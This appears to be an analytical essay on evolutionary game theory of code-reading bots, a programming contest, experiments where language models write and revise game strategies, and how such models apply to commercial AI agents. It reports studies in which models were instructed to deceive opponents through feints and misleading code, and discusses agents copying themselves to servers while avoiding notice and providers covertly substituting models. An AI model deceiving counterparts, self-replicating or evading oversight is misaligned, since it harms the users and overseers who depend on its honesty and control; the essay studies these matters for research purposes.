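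Some CloneBots did much better than others. Every match between two of them ended 300 to 200, and because the round number was stuck at 0, the same bot in each pair always got the 300. Their private sections determined which bot that was, even though the membership check ignored those sections and they never ran. By round 30, the most common CloneBot had 950 copies and the least common had eight. EarlyBirdMimicBot led at that point with 1,013 copies but died out in round 243. Taleuntum's CliqueZviBot, a genuine CloneBot, won two rounds later.

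Before the contest, Taleuntum had also simulated 160 rounds with eight of the programs. EarlyBirdMimicBot and two CloneBots ended with roughly equal shares, so EarlyBirdMimicBot's victory depended on which other programs took part, even when its disguise worked.

### How the contest compares with the models

The late rounds look like a competition between schemes that cooperate with their own copies but not quite as well with each other. Zvi explained in the comments on the final report that once everyone cooperates, the entry with the largest share wins, so the early rounds matter most. In an earlier comment, Zvi expected BendBot and a similar rival to score 250 each in half their matches and 247 each in the rest. With these scores, an entry that starts with 60% of the population needs about 1,060 rounds to reach 99%. This helps explain why the contest went on past round 1,200 even though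 its leader was clear by round 40. Chance also matters when the differences are this small, and lsusr described the later rounds of the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot as a random walk.

Automatic cooperation between copies also protected programs that would have failed in most of the models. From round 100, MeasureBot kept choosing 3 until its opponent gave in. Without the automatic points, two MeasureBots would have scored nothing against each other.

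The biggest difference from the models is that no new types entered after the start. A program that died out early could not return when conditions suited it better, and nobody could add a new one to exploit the survivors. The contest therefore shows which of 54 programs outlasted the others, but not whether the winner could resist an invasion. The winner, EarlyBirdMimicBot, might well have been vulnerable to a better version of itself. Multicore guessed that an additional entry combining EarlyBirdMimicBot's disguise with MeasureBot's early play would have won.

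The official result comes from a single run with random pairings, so it doesn't show how often EarlyBirdMimicBot would win. Zvi and Multicore suggested further tests, including repeating the same run, removing the simple programs and the helpers, and removing EarlyBirdMimicBot. Zvi also proposed making copies work out for themselves which one chooses 3 first, and playing 101 turns instead of 100. With 100 turns, two programs that alternate both score 250, whichever starts with 3. With 101, the one that starts with 3 wins 253 to 252, and over hundreds of rounds even one point per match could decide which survives. lsusr published the software and all the entries, so anyone can run these tests.

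## Testing programs written by language models

People who entered the contests described so far wrote a program once. A language model can write one in a minute, read the code of the opponent that beat it, and submit a new version for the next match. The program can therefore read its current opponent's code during the match, as FairBot does, or the model can read the opponent's previous program between matches and write a reply that does no reading at all. That previous program may be out of date, because the opponent's author can rewrite it too.

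Language models also change how new types arise, because a model can write a FairBot from scratch, whereas random edits rarely produce one. Suppose that FairBots arise among DefectBots ten times as often as CooperateBots arise among FairBots. The share of time that the earlier Markov chain for 100 programs spends at DefectBot then falls from about 9% to about 1%. The real ratio depends on the model and its instructions, so a tester has to measure it.

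### Predicting behavior from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a Python library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to find the correct answers. To stop models from recognizing a strategy by its name, they removed comments and class names in one version and replaced nearly all names with meaningless strings in another.

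The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without class names and 84% with meaningless ones. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, scored 87% on the original code and 83% on the scrambled code when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning mattered more than names did, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40% to 80%. Models did worse on the 85 strategies that involve chance.

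The question is easier than the one a cautious cooperator has to answer, because "yes" is correct for both CooperateBot and Tit for Tat. A high score therefore does not show that a model can tell naive cooperators from conditional ones. The remaining errors also matter in a population. If readers misjudged 12% of cooperators and 12% of defectors at random, Gauthier's condition implies that they would have to make up about 8% of a population of DefectBots before their share could grow.

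These scores are for models from 2025. A paper version of *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, which Michael Glass published in August 2026, tests newer models on strategies written in English. Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies to one another and decided in each of the 81 cases whether the dictator would share equally or take everything. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were about how strategies classify one another's treatment of third parties.

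Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because nobody can run a paragraph of English to find the right answer. One strategy, "Mirror", shares only with recipients that would share with it, so when two copies meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule. The model acting as judge chose sharing. FairBot's cooperation with its copy follows from Löb's theorem, but Mirror's depends on the judge's choice, and a different judge could decide otherwise.

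*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) keeps strategies in code and uses a language model as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's program.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2 write the programs for both players and rewrite them over ten rounds. They ran this ten times. In each round, the model saw the opponent's previous program and all earlier results, described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python. The finished program received the opponent's current code as text and could analyze it during the match. Each player had one of three instructions:

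- *Payoff-maximizing:* raise your own score and defend it.
- *Cooperative:* maximize your score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- *Deceptive:* maximize your score and mislead the opponent where that helps, including through how your code looks.

The programs played two games. One was a ten-move prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for every coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points.

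All three types of player generally scored best against cooperative players. The other two types exploited cooperative players only moderately, and deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified each new program's purpose. It found that cooperative players mostly defended themselves, while deceptive players attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly.

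One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to look one move ahead while appearing to follow a simpler rule. Its plan called for a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contains neither, and the instructions for writing code had forbidden comments. The program also appears to pass the two coins to its prediction routine in the wrong order, so it predicts that the opponent will chase the wrong coin. GPT-4o counted feints using the written plans as well as the code, so its count partly reflects what players intended rather than what their programs did.

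### Why the programs stopped reading

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used the text of its opponent's code. In both games, programs relied on it most in the first round and much less afterwards. This decline shows only how Kimi K2 revised its own programs, because reading did not lower their scores and they were not competing to leave copies. The earlier calculations showed that selection would produce such a decline if reading lowered scores.

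Repeated play explains it better. In the first round there is no earlier program to study, so a player can learn about its opponent before the first move only by inspecting the current code. From the second round on, the model has already read the opponent's last program, and each move in the match adds evidence. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of programs in later rounds as independent of the opponent's previous program, so the models were still responding to code, but between matches.

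In the prisoner's dilemma the programs also became simpler, often close to Tit for Tat. In the Coin Game they became more complex for most of the ten rounds but still read their opponents' code less, so a general trend towards simple programs cannot fully explain the decline in reading. Perhaps the code checks worked badly. A fairer test of reading would use single-move matches against a new opponent each time, so that neither past moves nor old programs help. If programs still read code under those conditions, the tester could subtract k points for reading and see how large k must be before they stop.

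The repetition also makes the cooperation harder to interpret. Two models that meet for ten rounds can punish a bad program by writing a harsher one in the next round. Their programs might therefore cooperate even if neither program would be safe in a one-shot program game.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In ten matches of 20 moves, the programs cooperated 85.5% of the time, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 wrote each program independently, so they would have defected if they had used CliqueBot's exact text comparison. But the instructions also suggested Tit for Tat as a fallback, and Tit for Tat alone would produce much the same record without comparing any code.

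*RevengeBench* (2026) could separate these explanations. A model writes programs to beat a fixed opponent after seeing no opponent code, code reconstructed from the opponent's behavior, or the real code. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in results between seeing no code and seeing the real code measures how much reading the code helps.

Language models that can read an opponent's code may make little use of it. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) let models see their opponent's previous program in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory.

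| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read the code least gained the most. Core War offers no reward for cooperation, so these figures measure only how well models find weaknesses. They still show that a tester should record both whether a model can open the code and how often it does.

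### Selection among three instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged the payoffs for each pairing of instructions and put them into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix of the three types. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so which one takes over depends on the starting mix. Since every type generally scored best against cooperative players, the deceptive population probably scores lower than the cooperative one, but a few cooperative newcomers cannot displace it.

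The types in this analysis are instructions to a model, not programs. A model told to maximize its payoff may well write a program that cooperates, so the Coin Game result does not mean that defection won.

Copying an instruction also has different effects from copying a program. Suppose the cooperative instruction produces FairBot 80% of the time and CooperateBot 20% of the time. If the model writes a fresh program from that instruction for each new member of the population, the share of CooperateBots stays near 20%, far below the two-thirds threshold. If new members copy existing programs instead, 20 CooperateBots in a population of 100 have a 30% chance of drifting to 67 when no defectors are present. Copying the instruction avoids this drift, but an update to the model could change what the instruction produces and move the whole population past the threshold at once.

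Small changes to the prompt can matter as much. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies could not read each other's code. From the paper's payoff tables, one can calculate when cooperative strategies do better than aggressive ones in a population of just those two types. With strategies from a plain request, cooperators need to make up more than 22% of the population for ChatGPT-4o and about 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the model is also prompted to criticize and revise its strategy before it is turned into code, cooperators do better at any share with either model.

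Duclaux and colleagues could prove most of the outcomes behind their payoff table, but in tests of programs written by language models, every entry is an average over a few runs. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of 0.22. A gap of 0.3 points might then be due to chance, and a gap that size could determine whether a population is stable. Researchers can check this by resampling the runs, rebuilding the table each time, and reporting how often each population remains stable.

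Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the stable populations approximate program equilibria, but tested them only against programs written under the other two instructions, not every possible program. For a closer test, one could freeze the winning programs, have a strong model write the most profitable reply to them, and add that reply to the population. No new types entered in this study, so no program could do what CooperateBot does and make the population vulnerable to defectors.

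Glass's nine strategies include an unconditional cooperator, "Generous", which could spread by drift. Two other strategies prevent this. "Cooperation coalition" takes everything from Generous, much as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. "Chivalry" uses the same rule as TitForTatBot. It treats each recipient as that recipient would treat Generous, so it punishes Cooperation coalition for exploiting Generous.

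With 60 units to divide and Glass's logarithmic payoffs, a player's payoff rises by 0.68 if it takes from a Generous player and falls by 3.43 if it loses a share from a Chivalry player. Exploitation is therefore worthwhile only if Generous is more than five times as common as Chivalry, whereas the corresponding ratio for CooperateBot and TitForTatBot was two.

Glass followed 2,000 random starting mixes under strong selection. About 80% ended with Generous nearly extinct and 20% with it protected. In both outcomes, nearly everyone shared. The model sets each strategy's next frequency according to its current payoff, regardless of how rare the strategy was. Even a nearly extinct strategy can return at once, so the result does not show whether conditional cooperators could grow from a single copy.

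### Evolutionary studies without code reading

Several other studies put language models under selection but let them respond only to past behavior. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models chose every move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma themselves. Most tournaments ran for five generations and began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. The models almost always survived. Google's Gemini exploited cooperators, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated them and all but one of its other rivals.

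Each setting had a single run, so luck may account for some of this. In one tournament, the researchers put a random player back into the population every generation. This tests whether the population withstands a familiar disturbance, but not a new strategy.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs for three games, half under instructions to serve the group and half under selfish instructions. In a population of 512, users copied the model and instructions of others who earned more, and occasionally switched at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

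| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a defector. A program that reads code could identify defectors, but in these games it would still need a way to withhold the benefit from them alone.

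In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied whether simulated hunter-gatherers could see each other's moral type. Agents that helped everyone survived in four of eight runs when types were visible and in all four runs when types were hidden. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging others takes time and leads to mistakes, which agents that help everyone avoid. This resembles a penalty for reading source code, but the difference could be due to chance. Given that these agents survived in eight of the twelve runs overall, they would survive in all four hidden-type runs about 14% of the time even if visibility had no effect.

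### When new programs keep arriving

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4.1 mini proposes and edits Core War programs each round, and a search keeps those that do best against the winners of earlier rounds. The best program joins the opponents for the next round. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different starting programs.

Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists. On average, each beat or tied with only 28% of 294 human-written programs. Over successive rounds, the winners did better against human-written programs they had not faced before. Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied.

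If the same happened in the prisoner's dilemma, such programs could recognize each other by FairBot's test but not by CliqueBot's. However, Core War is purely competitive, so its programs have no reason to cooperate, and we can't tell from them whether cooperation would survive.

The study also measured cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles were 77% less common when each new program had to face as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one. Keeping old opponents makes sense for training a robust program, but it could mislead someone studying a population. For example, a DefectBot that stayed on the list of opponents after dying out would hide CooperateBot's drift among FairBots.

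To study cooperation with this method, a researcher could start with a population of prisoner's dilemma programs, let successful ones copy their exact text and have a model add one rewritten program at a time. Extinct programs would stay extinct unless the model wrote them again. From the record of rewrites, the researcher could measure how often the model turns a FairBot, CooperateBot or DefectBot into one of the others.

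## Deciding whether the models describe deployed AI agents

A commercial AI agent is a language model that a company has connected to instructions, memory and tools so that it can act for a user, for instance by shopping, setting prices or writing code. Whether anything like FairBot would survive among such agents depends on payoffs and on how one agent replaces another.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a good general argument that some kind of selection applies to AI agents. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers met them when Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and AI agents meet them too. Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish agents, meaning those that spread at the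 expense of others. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

The three conditions don't guarantee that selection favors exploitation, because selection can lead FairBot to take over a population of DefectBots. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how agents treat people, though, and agents that cooperate with each other may do so at people's expense.

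The conditions also leave open what makes a variant spread. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which AI systems people use, copy or ban. They consider the intensity of selection crucial for predicting outcomes, and call for research into which ideas from evolutionary game theory need adapting for artificial agents. In *Import AI 440*, Clark comments on the Core War experiment described earlier and expects competition among millions of agents to produce broad evolution in AI systems and the software around them. The researchers in that experiment decided in advance that winning matches would determine which programs survived, but nobody has set such a criterion for AI agents in the economy.

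### What passes from one agent to the next

In the replicator equation, a program's copies are exactly like the original. Agents small enough to copy themselves come closest to this. The March 2026 post *Personality self-replicators* discusses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. An OpenClaw agent is defined by about 50 KB of text files, and the language model it uses runs elsewhere. An agent with access to a server could copy these files there and start a second instance. The agents that spread best would become more common, and any edit to their files would be a mutation.

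The post describes this as a risk that could soon become real, similar to computer viruses, not as something already happening on a large scale. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each cut such agents off, though this would be harder if the agents used open models. To spread, an agent would mainly need money, a server and a way to avoid notice. Cooperating with other agents would help only as far as it provided these.

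Copying an agent's text also doesn't guarantee that the copy will behave the same way. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, these agents install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn, so two copies soon have different files. If they compared their files as CliqueBot does, they would defect against each other. They would also cooperate with an agent that had identical files but ran on a different language model, even though it could behave differently.

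Larger models also change as they spread. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees also cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities.

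Hendrycks argues that selection needs only some resemblance between generations, so imitation of this kind is enough. That is right for selection in general, but which agents imitation produces depends on what the imitator can see. In a population with few defectors, FairBot's outputs look just like CooperateBot's. A developer that trains a new agent on those outputs may well get a CooperateBot, because the data contain hardly any examples of FairBot refusing to cooperate. Imitation would then produce naive cooperators more often than random edits do.

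### Why operators replace their agents

In the models, the payoffs from matches determine which programs spread. There is plenty of evidence about why companies change their language models, but most of it concerns factors other than match payoffs. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the House report's finding that American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The companies in the report used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Neither these reasons nor these uses depend on how well an agent does against other agents. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, Airbnb's chatbot runs on the Chinese model Qwen and Cursor's coding agent on Kimi.

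It is unclear how much price affects a model's use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that a 10% price cut raises a model's use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, put the increase at only 0.5 to 0.7%. Their figure comes from comparing different models, and it probably understates the effect of price because better models tend to cost more. Both studies use data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market.

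Shares can also change within weeks. Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d'IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026) summarizes data from the software company Databricks. Between late September and early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of the text that customers processed with proprietary models. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6%, even though it had the best score on Databricks' coding test. Fable cost $7.47 per task, compared with $1.62 for Opus. But price and score don't fully explain the change, because GPT-6 Luna had the same score as Opus and cost five cents per task.

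In the replicator equation, a rise like that of Opus requires a lead in growth rate of about 0.34 per week over the other models combined. Payoffs from matches would have to affect growth on a similar scale to make much difference. Suppose a product's weekly growth rate is its commercial appeal plus a tenth of its average payoff. An established FairBot then gains 0.2 from mutual cooperation, and a rare DefectBot gains nothing. If the defecting product's commercial appeal is more than 0.2 higher, it spreads despite FairBot's resistance to defectors.

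Small differences in payoff may not affect which agents companies use. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. A company is unlikely to spend weeks replacing a model to save a reading cost of 0.01 per match, although in the equation even that cost lets CooperateBot spread among FairBots.

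Pricing agents fit the models better. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) notes that sellers have an incentive to adopt language model agents only if they do well against standard pricing algorithms. An agent's payoff from encounters then gives the seller a direct reason to keep or replace it. But cooperation between sellers can mean high prices, so customers and regulators may want the cooperative agents to disappear.

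### Who meets whom

Agents on the web don't meet at random. The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines planned to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action over the browser agent Comet because it did not identify itself as an agent. Partner choice helped the cooperators in Frank's model only because they could tell who was honest, whereas a site that blocks every agent gives cooperative ones no advantage.

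Agents from the same supplier may also meet often. Among companies that named a main platform for running agents in a survey by Marshall (2026), 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (*69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If agents had these shares and met at random, about 18% of encounters would be between two agents from the same one of these three suppliers. If one supplier introduced a new kind of agent everywhere at once, those agents would therefore meet their own kind from the first day, unlike the lone FairBot in a population of DefectBots.

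### How many independent types there are

A few independent decisions can determine the behavior of a huge number of running agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application used one model for everything. If a supplier updates a model, all the applications that depend on it may change together.

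Drift depends on how many agents change independently. If a million do, a neutral newcomer has a one in a million chance of taking over. If three developers each control all of their own agents, the chance is one in three. The true chance is somewhere in between, because companies give the same model different instructions, and earlier experiments showed that instructions can change how it plays.

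New types are not rare either. According to Le Fil IA, developers have released about one new flagship model a week since May 2026. At that rate, about six others would have appeared during the six weeks Opus 5.5 was rising. That is far too many for the Markov chain used earlier, which can handle only one newcomer at a time.

The strongest objection to treating new agents as random mutants is that developers change agents deliberately. A developer can test a change before releasing it and abandon it if customers complain or lawyers object. The objection applies less to agents that copy themselves without supervision, though these could also edit their own files on purpose.

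Agents that share a supplier can also change their choices together. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that shopping agents choose more uniformly than people do, and that model updates can shift products' market shares substantially. Hammond and colleagues recommend using diverse models and deploying updates gradually to reduce the risk of many agents failing at once. Gradual deployment would also make the population more like those in the evolutionary models in which newcomers start at a small share.

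### Whether the visible code is the code that runs

The code of most commercial agents is not public. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were fully closed, and the developers of the other seven had published only the software around the model. Even access to a model's weights would not be enough for FairBot, because nobody knows how to prove what a large language model will do in a negotiation. Program games apply more directly if the model first writes a short program, as in the experiments described earlier, and then has to follow it.

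The parties must also be sure that this program is the one running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the same problem for customers who use a model over the internet and cannot see whether it is the one the provider advertises. The provider can also answer only some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that nobody can detect this from a single response, and proposes a statistical test that uses many. It reports that other tests, when they allow for the same legitimate settings as its own, cannot detect a 10% substitution rate from 200 requests.

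An operator that submits FairBot's code but runs DefectBot in even a tenth of its matches averages 2.1 points among FairBots instead of 2, and its partners average only 1.7 against it.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explains that outside auditors usually see only what any user sees and have no control over the provider's records or settings. Some operators could not accurately describe their own systems if asked. In a survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the organizations that answered could not say with confidence which of their own models were open-weight.

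Identity schemes solve part of the problem. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that websites could check, while six imitated ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they come from. But OpenAI could change the agent's behavior and keep using the same key.

Attestation goes further by having a secure processor sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, so a partner can check that a particular program is running. CliqueBot needs only the fingerprint, but FairBot also needs the program itself, or a proof about it that someone has tied to the fingerprint. For a language model agent, the fingerprint would have to cover the model, its instructions and its memory, and it would change whenever the agent learned something. The House report proposes an AI bill of materials,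 which would list a product's AI components. This would be easier to introduce than attestation and would help buyers trace a model's origin, but it would not show what an agent does in a particular match.

### Three developers who each control a third of the population

Suppose three developers each supply 33 of 99 agents. Each developer's agents all run the same program and switch together. Agents meet at random, and FairBot's reading cost k is 0.1. The developers take turns updating, and each chooses whichever of FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot would earn its own agents the most if the other two developers changed nothing.

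If all three start with FairBot, the first developer switches to CooperateBot, which doesn't have to read the other programs' source code. The population then repeats the following cycle.

| Programs of the three developers | Average payoff | Next update |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot, CooperateBot | 1.93 | A FairBot becomes CooperateBot |
| FairBot, CooperateBot, CooperateBot | 1.97 | The FairBot becomes DefectBot |
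| DefectBot, CooperateBot, CooperateBot | 1.33 | A CooperateBot becomes FairBot |
| DefectBot, FairBot, CooperateBot | 1.08 | The CooperateBot becomes FairBot |
| DefectBot, FairBot, FairBot | 0.82 | The DefectBot becomes CooperateBot |

The average over the cycle is 1.43, compared with 0.74 in the Markov chain for 100 programs with the same reading cost. The chain doesn't apply here because this population is always mixed after the first update.

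A reading cost also no longer makes DefectBot stable. If all three developers used DefectBot and one switched all of its agents to FairBot, those agents' average payoff would rise from 0 to 0.55, because they would meet each other in nearly a third of their matches. A developer that first tried FairBot on five or fewer agents would see them do worse than its DefectBots, and might abandon the change even though switching all of its agents would have raised their average payoff.

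The developers in this example respond only to the present. Each update raises the payoff of the developer that makes it, but each developer averages 1.43 over the cycle and would have averaged 1.90 if all three had kept FairBot. Developers that looked further ahead might therefore accept the reading cost.

Law and customers can also have more influence than in the earlier models. When the other two developers use CooperateBot, the third gets 2.02 per match by using DefectBot and 2.00 by using CooperateBot. The difference is small because its DefectBots get nothing when they meet each other. A fine or loss of business worth 0.05 per match would make CooperateBot the better choice, and all three developers would then stay with it. In a population of many small operators, a lone DefectBot gains a full point per match, so the same penalty would be too small. An agent that cooperates loses 1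 point and gives its partner 3, so a developer with more than about a third of the population recovers the loss through its own agents.

The number of developers also affects how quickly one scheme displaces another. Among 100 separate programs, scheme A, which uses fewer resources, took about 2 × 10⁶⁵ generations to displace scheme B. With three developers, only two have to switch together. If each tries the other scheme in 1% of rounds, this happens about once every 3,400 rounds. Moving from A back to B also takes two developers, so counting mutations no longer shows that A is stochastically stable. If the developers can talk, they can agree on a scheme without waiting for mutations.

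### Other ways to model the change

Companies may copy whoever seems most successful. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, describes models in which players on a network imitate their most successful neighbor. Imitation can give a different result from the replicator equation if companies judge by a few striking successes. Only a program that defects against a cooperator can get 3 points in a match, so copying the top scorer after one match spreads exploitation even when exploiters earn less on average. Volkov also reports the criticism that a player's payoff is not the same as its rate of reproduction. For AI agents, this is the difference between the profit an agent makes for its user and the number of people who then install it.

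Best-response and learning models are more suitable when the same agent or developer keeps adjusting to its opponents, as in the three-developer example. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning, a common learning method, reliably finds the best behavior for one learner under modest conditions but can cycle when several agents learn at once. They add that many results about whether learning settles down assume that all agents learn in the same way, which is unrealistic when competing companies build them.

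Economists' models of product adoption address the evidence on prices and switching costs most directly. In these models, customers choose between a few products that developers design to attract them. Cooperation with other agents would be one feature among many, and would raise sales if customers noticed the better deals it brought or if websites admitted only agents they trusted. Such a model should also let customers differ in loyalty. Aubakirova and colleagues found that most groups of new users soon stopped using an AI model, but about 40% of users in a few early groups were still active in the fifth month.

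For today's commercial agents, I would start with a model of a few developers and add selection among their customers. A selection model is a better starting point for agents that set prices, when many independent sellers choose them based on profit. It would also be the natural choice for agents that copy themselves, if these became common.

### Data that would decide between the models

The statistics from OpenRouter and Databricks show how much customers use each model, but not how the customers' agents fared against other agents. A useful dataset would record, for each agent, its model version and instructions, its partners, the outcome of each encounter, and when and why its operator replaced it.

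With such data, a researcher could separate selection from redesign using the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution. Let z be 1 for an agent that cooperates with its own kind and 0 for one that doesn't, let w be the factor by which that kind of agent multiplies over a period, and let Δz be the change in its behavior. With bars for averages, the change in the share of cooperative agents is

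Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term measures selection and the second measures changes within existing lines of agents. Suppose 40 of 100 agents are cooperative. Over three months, their number grows by 10% while the number of other agents stays the same. An update then makes half of the others cooperative. The cooperative share rises from 40% to 71%, with selection accounting for about two percentage points of the rise and the update for about 29. Someone who saw only the two shares might wrongly conclude that selection caused most of the rise.

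The timing and pattern of changes would help to distinguish the models further.

| What the data show | Model that fits |
|---|---|
| At equal price and quality, agents with higher match payoffs gain users steadily | Selection on match payoffs |
| Companies copy a prominent rival's agent, whatever its average payoff | Imitation of the successful |
| The same agents change how they act after their partners change | Learning or best response |
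| Cooperation changes on release dates, for many companies at once | A few developers |

A forced update would provide a natural experiment. When a supplier updates its model, some customers get the new version immediately and others stay on the old one for a while. A researcher could compare how often the two groups' agents cooperate and what they earn, then check whether the customers whose agents lost the most were the ones who switched suppliers.
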